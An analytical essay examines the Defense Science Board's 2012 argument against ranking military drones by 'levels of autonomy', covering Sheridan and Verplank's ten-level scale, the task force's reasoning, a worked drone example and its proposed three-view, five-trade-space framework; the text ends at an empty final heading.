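# The Defense Science Board's 2012 argument against autonomy levels

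## Autonomy scales and the 2012 task force

In July 2012 a panel of outside advisers told the United States Department of Defense to stop using "levels of autonomy" to rank its drones, ground robots and other uncrewed vehicles, which documents of the period call "unmanned". The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), which contains the recommendation, proposes a reference framework instead. Under the framework, designers would decide what the computer does and what people do for each job, at each rank of command and in each phase of a mission, and would make the trade-offs behind those choices explicit.

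A level of autonomy is a step on an ordered list. A person does everything at the bottom step, the machine does everything at the top, and the two share the work at the steps between. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, usually speak of "levels of automation". The term "level scale" covers scales of either kind.

### Functions and the ten levels

A drone surveillance flight involves steering the aircraft, planning its route, pointing the camera, monitoring the fuel and the radio link, and judging whether a truck in the picture matters. Each of these jobs is a function that a human, a computer or the two together can do. Deciding who or what does each one is called function allocation. Any project involves many of these decisions, and according to the Defense Science Board, designers have often made them implicitly, without considering the resulting costs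 of crew, upkeep or purchase.

Designers long assigned each function entirely to the human or entirely to the machine. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), an experimental study by Mica Endsley and David Kaber, describes this older practice and notes that researchers had since begun to discuss intermediate arrangements. People who only watch a machine tend to be bad at stepping in when it fails, and researchers hoped that an operator who kept part of the work would know what was going on and could take over. A level scale is a way of naming these intermediate arrangements.

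Most later autonomy scales build on one from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed what engineers then knew about operating underwater machines from a distance. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and moving parts that a person controls remotely. Murky water, signal delays and clumsy mechanical hands made the work hard. Engineers could not yet build a robot that could do one-of-a-kind jobs on the seabed by itself, so they were interested in what a computer could take over while a person stayed in charge. Under "supervisory control", the person gives the computer part of the work, monitors it, and takes back control when necessary.

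In the same laboratory, a student named T. L. Brooks was building a system of this kind called SUPERMAN. One sample program removed a nut from a bolt. The operator placed the mechanical hand on the nut and pressed a button to record the position. The computer then gripped the nut, turned the hand through 180 degrees and pulled. If the pull met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on the thread, and the computer let go, went back and turned again. Otherwise the nut was free, and control returned to the operator. The human's function was to find the nut and the computer's was to unscrew it, though the operator could interrupt at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

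Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels set out how far this sort of delegation can go. Slightly shortened, they run as follows:

1. The human does the whole job, up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the human need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the human may or may not perform it.
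5. The computer selects an action and performs it if the human approves.
6. The computer selects an action and informs the human in good time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always reports afterwards.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the human asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and reports only if it judges that the human should know.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, does it, and decides whether to report.

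Airliners have systems at several of the middle levels. The standard collision-avoidance system, at level 4, tells the pilot to climb or descend but leaves the flying to the pilot, who may refuse for good reason. At level 6, some aircraft respond to a loss of cabin pressure with a warning and a countdown, then turn aside and descend automatically if the crew do nothing. On certain twin-engine aircraft, a level 7 system corrects with the rudder as soon as one engine loses thrust on the take-off run, and the pilots learn of the correction from the movement of the pedals. Each level applies to one function under one condition, not to the whole aircraft.

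The Defense Science Board itself reads the original scale in this way, as a vocabulary for the state of play between human and machine at a given time during a mission. So, later, did its inventor. Canellas and Haga (2020), writing about automated cars, report Sheridan's explanation that he never intended the levels as "a prescription for designing automation". (The task force, which cites Sheridan's 1992 textbook, credits his early work to NASA. The 1978 report came out of a Navy contract, and a Naval Ocean Systems Center report on an underwater manipulator names the Office of Naval Research as the sponsor of his undersea research. Nothing in the argument turns on this.)

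### The Pentagon's four levels

By the time the task force met, level scales had moved from the laboratory into military planning. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* (2011), a 25-year plan for air, ground and sea vehicles, has a chapter on autonomy, in large part because of staffing. The Air Force was aiming to keep 65 drone patrols in the air around the clock and needed 1,750 pilots to sustain them, while budgets left little room for more people. Under the heading "Transcending to Higher Levels of Autonomy", the roadmap prints a four-level scale, which it introduces as the description people refer to most.

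| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human operated | A person makes every decision. The system may report what it senses but controls nothing by itself. |
| 2 | Human delegated | The vehicle performs functions such as engine control once a person has switched them on. Person and machine do not work the same function at once. |
| 3 | Human supervised | The system carries out a wide variety of activities under general permission or direction. Either side can start an action, the system only within its current tasks. |
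| 4 | Fully autonomous | The system turns goals from people into tasks and performs them without further interaction. A person can still step in or change the goals, perhaps after a long delay. |

Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 list graded how a job was handled, including whether the computer reported back. The roadmap's table mostly grades the vehicle or system instead, and its heading presents the grades as steps toward greater autonomy. This fits the surrounding text's claim that uncrewed systems must become highly autonomous to realise their potential.

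The roadmap's text makes two cautionary points that a manager who used only its four-row table would have missed. Just before the table, the roadmap calls for a level of autonomy that changes during use with the operator's workload and apparent intent, an idea known as "sliding autonomy". It also warns that automation can draw human attention away from oversight in matters with lethal consequences.

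The chapter's opening sentence comes, with a footnote, from the memorandum that set up the task force in March 2010. The memorandum referred to unprecedented "degrees of autonomy" entering military systems, and the roadmap changed "degrees" to "levels". Probably nobody meant much by the change, but it suggests how natural the word "levels" had become. The roadmap appeared in October 2011, the month the task force stopped gathering information, and the task force's bibliography lists the 2009 edition. The task force was criticizing a general practice, of which the four-level table is a late and convenient example.

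### The task force and its charge

The Defense Science Board is a standing committee of outside experts that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice. To study a particular question, it forms a task force, which investigates and writes a report. The Department of Defense does not have to follow the advice, and a notice at the front of the 2012 report states that the conclusions and recommendations do not necessarily represent the department's official position.

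The request came from Ashton Carter, then Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, whose office oversaw the buying of weapons and equipment. The task force worked for this office and addressed its report to it. The office also published the roadmap containing the four-level table.

Carter's terms of reference, dated 29 March 2010, express his belief that technology had made "unprecedented, perhaps unimagined, degrees of autonomy" possible and his concern that the services might hobble new uncrewed systems with habits from crewed ones. He set the task force nine tasks. It was to review the technology and the services' plans, look for missed opportunities, and identify openings for "more aggressive application of autonomy". It was also to consider the effects on staffing and training, the needs of testing, how adversaries might use autonomy, and the new weaknesses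 that reliance on it might create. One task concerned systemic barriers, including "failures of imagination". At the end, Carter asked for a roadmap to the battlefield potential of autonomy, "as rapidly and efficiently as possible". None of the nine tasks mentions level scales. The task force raised that subject itself, and it called the existing effort to draw up vehicle autonomy roadmaps counter-productive.

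Robin Murphy, a robotics researcher at Texas A&M University, and James Shields of the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory co-chaired the task force. Its ten members came from academia, the military and industry. Adele Howe of Colorado State University and Raymond Mooney of the University of Texas were artificial intelligence researchers. Two retired Air Force generals and a retired admiral knew the military, the customer for autonomous systems. Northrop Grumman, BAE Systems and Lockheed Martin each had someone on the panel, and Northrop Grumman and Lockheed Martin were also among the six manufacturers that briefed it. A panel with this membership was unlikely to be hostile to autonomous systems. It heard 24 briefings in all, including the Air Force's plan for drones up to 2047, a 25-year Army roadmap and a Marine Corps roadmap for ground vehicles.

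David Woods of Ohio State University, a specialist in how people and machines share demanding work, is the most important member for the argument about levels. In 2006 he and Erik Hollnagel had published *Joint Cognitive Systems*, part of a line of research that treats people and their machines as one unit, to be designed and judged together. The report adopts this idea, and nearly the same phrase, when it describes all autonomous systems as "joint human-machine cognitive systems". Woods wrote or co-wrote more than a dozen of the works in its bibliography. The objection to levels therefore came from an established school of research, and the panel is unlikely to have discovered it during its briefings.

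The co-chairs' covering letter is dated 11 June 2012, eight months after the task force finished gathering information. It says the task force reviewed many Defense Department-funded studies of autonomy levels and found them "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process". The board forwarded the report on 19 July with a second letter, which endorses every finding and urges the department to embrace the new framework. The second letter never mentions levels, so an official who read only that letter would not have learned that the framework was meant to replace them.

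The two letters agree that autonomy is valuable and that the department was using too little of it. The June letter lists proven capabilities that the services were neglecting: automatic take-off and landing, flying a route from point to point, returning to base after a loss of communications, and path planning. The causes included poor design, scattered research and the haste of two wars, in which equipment went to the front without enough training or a settled idea of how to use it. As a result, operators did not trust the machines to work as intended.

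This was also the part that the public heard. The report came out in September 2012, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* put the message in its title, adding drily that the board was not calling for Skynet, the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films. Goldsmith (2012), in *Defense Science Board on Autonomous Systems*, reprinted part of a news story by Spencer Ackerman that opened with science advisers wanting "far greater autonomy" for military robots. Neither post mentions levels. Ackerman quoted the report's line against treating autonomy "as a widget or 'black box'", but left out the complaint about levels that the line was part of.

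The 2012 task force wanted the military services to use more autonomy, although its argument against autonomy levels can sound at first like an argument against autonomy itself. It used the word more narrowly than the press or some commanders did, to mean any capability that people delegate to a machine, within limits that its designers have set and with some level of human supervision. It argued that level scales hindered wider use because they focused designers on the computer at the expense of the people working with it, and because they fed the fear of machines beyond anyone's control.

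## The task force's case against levels

The task force argued against levels in two short passages, one in the executive summary and one in a section of the technical chapter headed "Defining Levels of Autonomy is Not Useful". Neither passage sets out the steps in order. The co-chairs' slides are briefer still: Murphy and Shields (2012), in *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*, tell the department to abandon efforts to define levels, and the only support they offer is a list of common misperceptions about autonomy. In order, the argument runs roughly as follows:

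1. Autonomy is a capability of people and machines working together. It is not a property that a vehicle has by itself.
2. A mission consists of many functions, and several of them run at once.
3. People and computers can divide each function differently.
4. The division can change during the mission.
5. So a system can be at several levels at the same moment, and at other levels a minute later.
6. So no single level describes a system for a whole mission.
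7. Programmes that treat levels as milestones concentrate on the computer and neglect the people who work with it.
8. The results are brittle designs, extra staff and needless fear of the machines.
9. So the department should give levels up.

Steps 1 to 6 are conceptual claims about what a level can describe, and anyone can check them by thinking about a single aircraft. Steps 7 and 8 are causal claims about what happened inside programmes, and settling them requires evidence about those programmes. The task force doesn't point out this difference, so a reader who accepts the first six steps may feel committed to the last two.

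### Autonomy as a capability

To support step 1, the Defense Science Board cites a principle of Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence research. A program's information, computing time and algorithms limit what it can do, so the designers of an uncrewed vehicle determine how independent it can be. This is a good reply to anyone who imagines a drone with a will of its own, but it does not show that autonomy belongs to people and machines jointly. Even if a vehicle had strict limits, its autonomy could belong to the vehicle alone.

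The task force also argues that an autonomous capability has no value apart from the mission, the surroundings, the users and the vehicle. That is true, but the value of an aircraft's range also depends on the mission, and range is still a property of the aircraft.

The levels themselves give step 1 better support. At level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 list, the computer selects an action and performs it if the human approves. Nobody could tell from a drone alone that it was at level 5, because the description includes a person who approves or refuses. Most of the ten levels describe a similar relation between a human and a computer. Step 1 is therefore a sound objection to grading vehicles, as the Pentagon's 2011 roadmap mostly did, but not to Sheridan and Verplank's list, which graded how a human and a computer share a job.

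The task force also objects that level scales imply discrete levels of intelligence. It compares a planning program with a health-management program. The planning program may find better routes than any person could, but people do not see it as taking initiative. The health-management program does take initiative when it reroutes signals inside the vehicle, but its solution may not be the best one available. Neither program is simply more intelligent than the other, so they cannot be properly ranked on a single scale of intelligence. This objection does not apply to the original list either, because its levels are based on who decides and who is told about the decision, and a machine can make decisions without being intelligent.

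### One drone at several levels

Steps 2 to 6 are easier to judge with a case in view. Suppose that a drone is watching a road. At one moment, four of its functions have these levels on the ten-level list:

| Function | What happens | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Stabilisation | The autopilot makes constant small corrections that nobody approves or hears about. | 10 |
| Replanning | The computer works out a route around bad weather and flies it if the operator approves. | 5 |
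| Target identification | An analyst watches the video and judges what the truck on the road is. | 1 |
| Lost-link return | The computer monitors the radio link and, if the link fails, turns for home without asking. | 10 |

The individual grades are debatable. The return home, for instance, follows a rule that people wrote. But even if some grades changed, the functions would not all have the same one.

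A single level for the drone could be the minimum, maximum or mean of the levels of its four functions. The minimum is 1, the same as for an aircraft that a person flies entirely by hand. The maximum is 10, the same as for a drone that does everything by itself, including choosing targets. The mean is 6.5, but a second drone with levels 7, 7, 6 and 6 for the same functions has the same mean. On the second drone, the computer decides what the truck is and tells the analyst in time for the analyst to object. The mean doesn't show that difference between the drones, which would matter a great deal to a commander.

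The mean also depends on how the levels are numbered. The numbers from 1 to 10 only put the levels in order, since nobody has shown that the step from 9 to 10 is the same size as the step from 4 to 5. Renumbering the top level as 20 would keep that order but raise the first drone's mean to 11.5, while the second drone's would stay at 6.5. Renumbering can even reverse the ranking of two drones. A drone at 7, 7, 7 and 6 has a mean of 6.75, which is above the first drone's mean under the old numbers and below it under the new ones.

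No formula can produce a single label that shows the level of each of a drone's functions. Four functions with ten possible levels each allow 10,000 combinations, so any rule that turns these into ten labels must give the same label to at least 1,000 of them. A real drone has many more than four functions, so even more combinations would share a label.

Suppose the radio link fails and the lost-link function takes over the flight. The operator can no longer approve a route, so replanning either moves to a higher level or stops, and the analyst has no live video. The levels in the table are out of date within seconds, although nobody has altered the drone or its software. This is step 4 of the argument, and it refutes an assumption the task force found in the studies it reviewed, that designers can build a class of vehicles to operate at one level for an entire mission.

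The roadmap's four-level scale also has no single level that fits this drone. Target identification is "human operated", stabilisation is closest to "human delegated", and replanning is near "human supervised".

### What the example leaves standing

The drone example refutes the single label, but it cannot refute levels as such, because it uses them. If *a*(*f*, *t*) is the level of function *f* at time *t*, the single-label view requires *a* to have the same value for every function and every time. The value varies in the example, but nothing there suggests that *a* has no value at all. The Defense Science Board's objection that a system can be "in more than one discrete level simultaneously" also assumes that levels exist, so it cannot refute them either.

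Someone who accepts steps 1 to 6 can therefore keep levels and assign them function by function. Parasuraman, Wickens and Sheridan, the same Sheridan as in the 1978 list, proposed something close to this in 2000. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* gave separate levels to four kinds of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The task force's bibliography does not include the paper, and its two passages against levels do not discuss the proposal. This is a serious gap, since the proposal meets the main conceptual objection while keeping levels, which the task force wanted to abolish.

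The task force could have taken its objection further by asking how finely to divide the functions. "Target identification" includes noticing that something is there, drawing an analyst's attention to it and judging what it is. In its survey of the technology, the task force reports that software could recognise well-specified objects in favourable conditions and, in harder conditions, could still mark areas of interest for an analyst to check. A level of 1 for target identification might then hide the fact that the computer does the noticing at level 3 while the analyst does all the judging, just as a single level for the drone hid differences between its functions. The same objection would apply to each smaller job, but in practice a designer would stop dividing once a finer division made no difference to what anyone had to build, display or learn. The objection therefore makes per-function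 levels rough but not meaningless.

### From vocabulary to ladder

The technical chapter gives two reasons why levels failed as a basis for development roadmaps. The first is that planners working from popularised versions of Sheridan's list mistook a descriptive vocabulary for a set of milestones. The task force identifies four mistaken inferences: that autonomy simply means handing a complete task to a computer, that a vehicle operates at a single level, that the levels are discrete, and that each level is harder to reach than the one below.

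The task force mentions the fourth mistake only in passing, but it matters most for a roadmap, which has to list capabilities in the order engineers can build them. The levels do not give that order. According to the task force, engineers first applied the term "autonomy" to the fly-ball governor, a device with spinning weights that regulated steam engines. A governor adjusts the engine without human approval and does not report what it has done, so it sits at or near level 10, even though it has no computer. Some arrangements in the middle of the list are much harder to build. The task force's review of planning software describes "mixed initiative" systems, in which a person guides the search for a plan or changes the result, as the least mature part of the field. Researchers still had to work out when such a program should consult the user and how it should explain its reasoning. A roadmap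 that treats shared control as a stage on the way to full automation may therefore schedule the harder task first.

People commonly thought of autonomy as a ladder. In April 2014, an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine described the Predator and Reaper drones as "just a waypoint on the road to fully autonomous systems", and introduced the task force's study in the next paragraph. The phrase illustrates the attitude but does not show that the attitude came from Sheridan's list, since people can imagine a road to full autonomy without having seen a numbered scale.

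Canellas and Haga mention Sheridan's disclaimer about prescribing designs alongside researchers who consider the levels worth discarding altogether. The disclaimer supports the task force's account of the levels' history, but it is not a reason to discard them, because a list that is a poor guide to design can still be a useful description.

The task force's second reason is that the roadmaps ignored research on autonomy. According to the task force, this research shows that a mission consists of changing functions, many of which run at the same time and each of which can have its own allocation. This repeats steps 2 to 4 as a criticism of the roadmaps. The passage cites none of the research and names none of the roadmaps, so a reader cannot check how far the criticism applies. It does not fit every document equally well, since the text of the 2011 roadmap, for example, called for sliding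 autonomy.

Both reasons count against using levels as milestones, but not against using them as a vocabulary. The task force attributes the latter use to Sheridan and does not criticise it. The section's heading and the final recommendation go further than these reasons support, and only the alleged harms could justify that.

### The alleged harms

The task force's causal claim is that when a programme adopts a level as its target, its developers build the computer functions that the level seems to require. They pay less attention to functions that nobody has made explicit, and to the displays and tools that would show operators whether the machine is pursuing the mission's priorities. On this account, the finished system is brittle, meaning that it works well in expected conditions but fails abruptly outside them. When conditions change, the service has to add people to do what the machine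 cannot. Operators who cannot see what the system is doing do not trust it, and the service struggles to use it for new missions.

The task force also warns that presenting autonomy as a self-contained "black box" leads commanders to see themselves as opposed to the computer. It would tell them instead that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier, sailor, airman or Marine is. The comparison may not reassure every commander, because soldiers under orders still make decisions that their commanders did not foresee, and a nervous commander may worry that machines will do the same.

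It is also unclear how much levels contribute to this fear. The executive summary traces it to the word "autonomy", which conjures up computers taking uncontrolled action. The technical chapter says that attempts to define autonomy "may be contributing" to the fear, and that framing autonomy as levels reinforces it. If the word itself causes most of the fear, a new framework for "autonomous systems" will not do much to reduce it.

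The claim about design is less hedged. The Defense Science Board states that the use of levels as a roadmap "has created a focus on machines" and has led to designs without overall resilience. Yet neither passage against levels names a programme harmed by adopting a level, or compares programmes that used a scale with programmes that did not. Their only footnote cites Sheridan's 1992 textbook. Elsewhere the task force gives a partial explanation for heavy staffing that does not depend on a level scale. In the rush to war, the services used remotely operated demonstration aircraft in ways their designers had not intended.

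The drone example illustrates how a scale could do harm, though it isn't evidence that one did. A programme manager who has to raise the drone's average from 6.5 to 7.5 could do so by moving replanning from level 5 to level 9. The computer would then change the route by itself and tell the operator only if it judged that the operator should know. The programme would meet its target, but the aircraft's route might surprise the operator. If the developers instead gave the analyst software that suggests what the truck might be, target identification would move from level 1 to level 3, and the average would rise by only half a point. A manager who wanted the higher score would therefore choose the replanning change. Yet the analyst's software might do more for the mission, since the task force estimates that about a third of the staff who support Air Force drones process and interpret sensor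 data.

The conceptual claim could be true even if the causal claim is false. Everyone in a programme might know that "level 3" was a crude label, put it on the cover of a briefing and still design each function with care. The causal claim could also be true of a conceptually sound scale. Separate levels for each function would describe the drone accurately, but managers who read the numbers as marks out of ten could still press developers to raise every one of them. The defence of per-function levels therefore answers steps 5 and 6 but does not answer steps 7 and 8. The spread of levels on one drone also does not prove that scales made real systems brittle.

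It is also unclear which way the scales push. If they lead designers to aim for higher levels, one would expect too much autonomy, but the task force's main complaint was that the services used too little. Its findings offer a partial answer. Research and purchasing had concentrated on navigation and neglected perception, planning and work with people, and fear discouraged commanders from using the autonomy they had. The scales could lead to too much autonomy in one place and too little in another, but a theory that can explain both is hard to test unless its supporters say beforehand which result to expect where.

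### Tensions in the task force's position

After rejecting discrete levels, the task force calls system autonomy a continuum. At one end people make every decision, and at the other they delegate many functions and keep only high-level supervision. This resolves the complaint about discreteness but not the other problem, because a continuum still gives each whole system one position on one line. The drone in the example has no such position. In its next sentence, the task force describes concurrent functions with different amounts of human involvement, which are hard to place on that line.

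The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) later questioned whether a single continuum is enough. His framework for human-centred artificial intelligence treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, and he wants designers to seek high levels of both. On the task force's continuum, people appear to lose control as they delegate more.

Other chapters also use the language of levels. The chapter on acquisition explains how testing must change "as the level of autonomy increases", and the chapter on adversaries warns that "higher levels of on-board autonomy" would protect enemy vehicles from jamming. Most of this is harmless. One can call a drone more autonomous than another without ranking all drones, provided that it is at least as high in every function and higher in at least one. By this test, a drone at 10, 6, 1 and 10 is more autonomous than the drone in the example, but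 the drone at 7, 7, 6 and 6 cannot be ranked against the example drone.

The passage on space systems is harder to defend. It sorts them partly by "degrees of autonomy (ranging from limited to full autonomy)", although the task force insists elsewhere that full autonomy does not exist. An appendix repeats much of the passage but replaces the degrees with the specific cognitive functions that designers allocate to the system. Someone seems to have corrected the wording in the appendix but not in the chapter. The discussion of teamwork contains a similar slip. The task force describes a style of teamwork in which the machine has "sole responsibility for the mission", then condemns the idea that a machine must be either fully autonomous or under complete remote control. The surrounding text softens this, since people still have to assign the task, confirm that the machine has the right instructions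 and use what it brings back.

The task force's advice on purchasing is in tension with its objection to treating autonomy as a "widget" or a discrete component. It wants the services to buy autonomy software separately from the vehicle, as a package with published interfaces that any contractor could modify. The two positions are compatible if separate contracts still serve a joint design. The task force had a good reason to separate the purchases, because hardware milestones tended to crowd out decisions about software. But a separate package is easy to mistake for a widget, and an appendix on maritime systems warns that "plug and play" modules are likely to cause failures.

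Finally, the task force says that attempts to define autonomy have wasted time and money, yet it offers two definitions of its own. The executive summary defines autonomy as a capability that makes a particular action of a system automatic or, within programmed limits, self-governing. The technical chapter defines it as a capability that helps the larger human-machine system to accomplish a mission. A possible defense is that the task force objected only to definitions that treat autonomy as a component. But only its second definition clearly avoids that fault, because the first does not mention people. Bornstein (2015) used the first definition to introduce *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, his briefing to industry on the Pentagon's autonomy research.

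## The three views and five trade-offs proposed in place of levels

The task force recommended that designers examine a proposed system through three "views" instead of assigning it a level. The cognitive echelon view sorts functions by the people they serve, from the pilot of one vehicle to the commander of a whole mission. The timeline view covers how people and computers divide the work before, during and after the main part of a mission. The trade-space view lists five pairs of qualities in which improving one tends to reduce the other.

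According to the Defense Science Board, programme managers and developers should go through all three views when they write requirements, design the system and review the design, so that somebody makes each allocation deliberately. The task force also hoped the views would help commanders picture what a new capability would change for them.

### The cognitive echelon view

The framework has three cognitive echelons. An echelon is a layer of command, and a cognitive echelon is a tier of users who share a span of control.

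| Tier | Users | Functions | What software could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Pilot, sensor operator | Moving the vehicle, operating its sensors, communicating, monitoring its condition | Turn waypoints into a flight path, keep a camera on a target, turn raw sensor data into target tracks |
| Section | Section or team leader, team members | Planning and replanning, coordinating several vehicles | Generate possible courses of action, watch for failures, coordinate companion vehicles |
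| Mission | Mission commander, executive officer, intelligence analysts, support staff | Assessing the situation, planning for different scenarios, managing contingencies | Assign dozens of vehicles to dozens of targets, find the relevant items in a mass of data |

For each function, a designer records whether a human, a computer or both do it now. The list shows which work people still do by hand. When the task force did this for the whole department, it found that most autonomy was in the vehicle tier. Staff still assigned aircraft to targets largely by hand, although optimisation software suits a problem of that size, with several sensor and weapon options for each aircraft. The task force also marked functions, such as detecting vehicle faults and planning for contingencies, where the services barely used technology that laboratories had proven.

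Small drones that soldiers fly themselves are an example of what the exercise can reveal. Often one person flew the drone while another watched the raw video, sometimes for hours. The task force thought that existing software could let one part-time operator control several drones. Instead of steering, a soldier would tell the software what type of object to look for and where. The software, which could run on an ordinary laptop, would plan the flight path based on the terrain, the drone's performance and the camera's field of view, and would alert the soldier when it detected something.

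The echelon view also draws attention to coordination between tiers, because the difficult problems move there as software takes over work within each tier. When the drone watching a road loses its radio link and turns for home, the lost-link function, which belongs to the vehicle tier, may work exactly as designed. But the commander loses sight of the road, and the team leader has to find another aircraft. A designer who examined only the vehicle would see no problem. Assigning the lost-link function a level would not help either, because the level describes only how the computer turns back without asking, not who else the decision affects.

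### The timeline view

The Defense Science Board divides a typical mission into initiation, implementation and termination. During initiation, software can plan routes, prepare for contingencies and handle take-off. Implementation is the steady middle phase, when a drone follows its waypoints and software can watch for changes that make part of the plan obsolete. During termination, software can sort the collected data, bring the vehicle home and land it. The services had put most of their effort into the middle phase, so the task force saw neglected opportunities at the beginning and end.

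The task force draws the echelon and timeline views separately, but a designer could combine them in a grid. For the road-watching drone, the grid might look like this:

| Tier | Initiation | Implementation | Termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | The computer takes off, and the pilot can abort. | The computer flies the route, and the sensor operator points the camera. | The computer flies home and lands. |
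| Section | The team leader limits what the aircraft may change by itself. | The computer proposes a route around bad weather, and the team leader approves it. | The team leader releases the aircraft for another task. |
| Mission | The commander decides which roads matter most, and the computer proposes which drones to send. | An analyst judges what the truck on the road is. | The computer marks parts of the recorded video, and analysts review them. |

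The team leader sets limits during initiation. The task force suggests that people use this planning phase to specify how much authority they are delegating and within what bounds. Before take-off, for example, the team leader could decide whether a drone that loses its link should return at once or keep filming for another 20 minutes. Nobody can make that choice after the link fails. A level scale has no obvious place for this choice, since the drone acts without approval either way.

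A designer would still need Sheridan and Verplank's list of levels, or something very like it, to fill in the grid precisely. The framework allows for shared functions, but the task force provides no vocabulary for the many ways of sharing them. For example, the entry "the computer proposes a route, and the team leader approves it" matches level 5 of the list. The first two views are therefore compatible with per-function levels, and they add the tiers and the phases, which per-function levels lack.

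### The balloon and the five trade spaces

The trade-space view has no counterpart in a level scale. The task force pictures a system's capability as a balloon that autonomy inflates. Five trade-offs can "pop the balloon" or limit its growth if designers ignore them. The metaphor shows that adding autonomy brings gains until some neglected quality fails. It illustrates a trade-off less well, because a designer making a trade-off gives up some of one quality to get more of another, whereas a burst balloon is a total loss.

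Murphy's later slides, *Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems and HADR*, make this more exact with a diagram of the framework that includes small plots of performance against variation from nominal conditions. On such a plot, a brittle system's curve would be high under expected conditions but drop steeply once they varied slightly. A resilient system's curve might start lower but would fall gradually.

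The table below lists the task force's five trade spaces. The report has no separate list of warning signs for "perspectives", so that entry comes from the report's description of an imbalance.

| Trade space | Qualities to balance | Benefit | Unintended consequence | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Optimality and resilience | More precise results in well-understood situations | Greater brittleness | Occasional surprising breakdowns; more staff or training than promised; creeping costs from complexity |
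| Plans | Efficiency and thoroughness | Balanced use of computing resources | A system locked into a wrong plan or unable to revise it well | Missed early signs of trouble; a plan that does not match the situation; improvised replanning that misses important constraints |
| Impact | Centralised and distributed control | Action at the appropriate echelon | High cost of coordination | Underused vehicles; unjustified mistrust or excessive trust; side effects that operators miss; micromanagement |
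| Perspectives | Local and global views | Detail suited to the area under observation | Data overload and slower decisions | Difficulty in finding interesting events; slow, error-prone inference about things people should see at once |
| Responsibility | Short-term and long-term goals | Trust, because the handling of risk suits the mission's goals | Breakdown of collaboration and coordination | Avoidable damage in friendly-fire events; failures blamed on human error; mistrust or excessive trust; groups shifting risk or blame to one another |

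The fitness trade space exists because an algorithm is optimal only for the situations its designers modelled. A planner that finds the route with the lowest fuel use might leave the drone without a reserve when the wind changes. The task force adds that when a new capability gives commanders spare capacity, they tend to use it for new goals. The system then runs close to its limits and has little capacity left for surprises.

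The problem in the plans trade space is that the assumptions that save a planner computing time can also stop it from detecting that the situation has changed. Suppose the drone's plan is to film a stretch of road because a convoy is using it. If the convoy turns off, an efficient program may keep filming the empty road. The task force proposes software that represents the intent behind a plan, checks events against that intent, and uses more computing power or a different algorithm when the plan runs into difficulty.

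The impact trade space concerns where decisions should be made and information held. On a stealth mission, for instance, an aircraft may need more autonomy on board. The warning signs are distributed vehicles left unused because commanders mistrust them, surprises when commanders trust them too much, and micromanagement when commanders centralise too much.

The perspectives trade space arises because a view at one scale hides things at another. A camera zoomed in on one truck cannot show a second truck approaching from a mile away. The task force wanted displays that help people move between views and software that keeps redirecting their attention to important events.

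The responsibility trade space is harder to interpret because its name in the table refers to goals, but most of the discussion is about which duties people should delegate to the vehicle. The two seem to be connected because a person who hands over the short-term work of managing the aircraft can attend to the mission's longer-term aims. The task force's remedies include clearer ways to express the limits on an autonomous capability.

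The table defines benefits inconsistently. Under "fitness", the benefit comes from optimality, and too much optimality causes brittleness. Under "plans", the benefit comes from a good balance between efficiency and thoroughness, while the unintended consequence comes from too much efficiency. The task force does not list a consequence of too much thoroughness, so a designer using the table could overcorrect and build a planner so thorough that the weather changes before it finishes.

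### What the Predator figures show

The Defense Science Board illustrates three of the trade spaces with the Predator, a surveillance drone that the Air Force later armed. Under "fitness", it reports that planners had expected 20 orbits, or continuous patrols, for reconnaissance, surveillance and target acquisition. Demand then rose to 85 orbits of integrated sensor coverage around the clock. This exceeded the designed capacity, so it was "not uncommon" for 170 people to support one combat air patrol.

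Demand had therefore grown to 4.25 times the expected number of patrols. At 170 people each, 85 patrols would need 14,450 people and 20 patrols would need 3,400. But more patrols do not by themselves require more people per patrol. Some of the 170 are needed because the work continues around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post always filled takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each. On that basis, 170 people fill about 40 posts at any one time. The task force does not say how many people supported a patrol before demand rose, so the overload may have added many of these posts or only a few.

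The example also fits a trade-off between optimality and resilience only loosely, since it does not involve an optimal algorithm. It illustrates the human side of the argument much better, because commanders found the drones useful and asked for more than the system could comfortably supply.

Under "perspectives", the task force reports that the growth in Predator data led to a 30% increase in the analysts needed to sort it, yet only 5% of the data reached the dismounted soldier. The increase in analysts supports the complaint about data overload, but 5% might be far too little or quite enough, because most hours of road video show nothing of interest and a soldier on foot could not watch them all anyway. The task force does not give the share of important events that soldiers heard about in time to act, which would be more useful.

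Under "responsibility", the task force says that 30% of the Predator's operating costs "could be reduced" if the aircraft took off and landed by itself. It is unclear whether the whole 30% would disappear or only part of it, but the amount is large either way. The task force says elsewhere that automatic take-off and landing were making drones safer in the organisations that used them. If the change saves money and makes flying safer, it is hard to see what the trade-off was. The services had missed an opportunity, which would have appeared directly in the first two views as manual work in the vehicle tier during initiation and termination.

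The figures also cast doubt on the task force's claim that the trade-space view helps link symptoms such as extra staff to their source. Extra staff are a symptom of at least three of the five imbalances. They work around the system's limits under "fitness", coordinate the vehicles under "impact", and sort the data under "perspectives". A manager with 170 people on a patrol could not tell from the total which trade-off was out of balance. A breakdown by job would help, since an unusually large number of analysts, for example, would suggest a problem with "perspectives".

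### Swapped definitions and older labels

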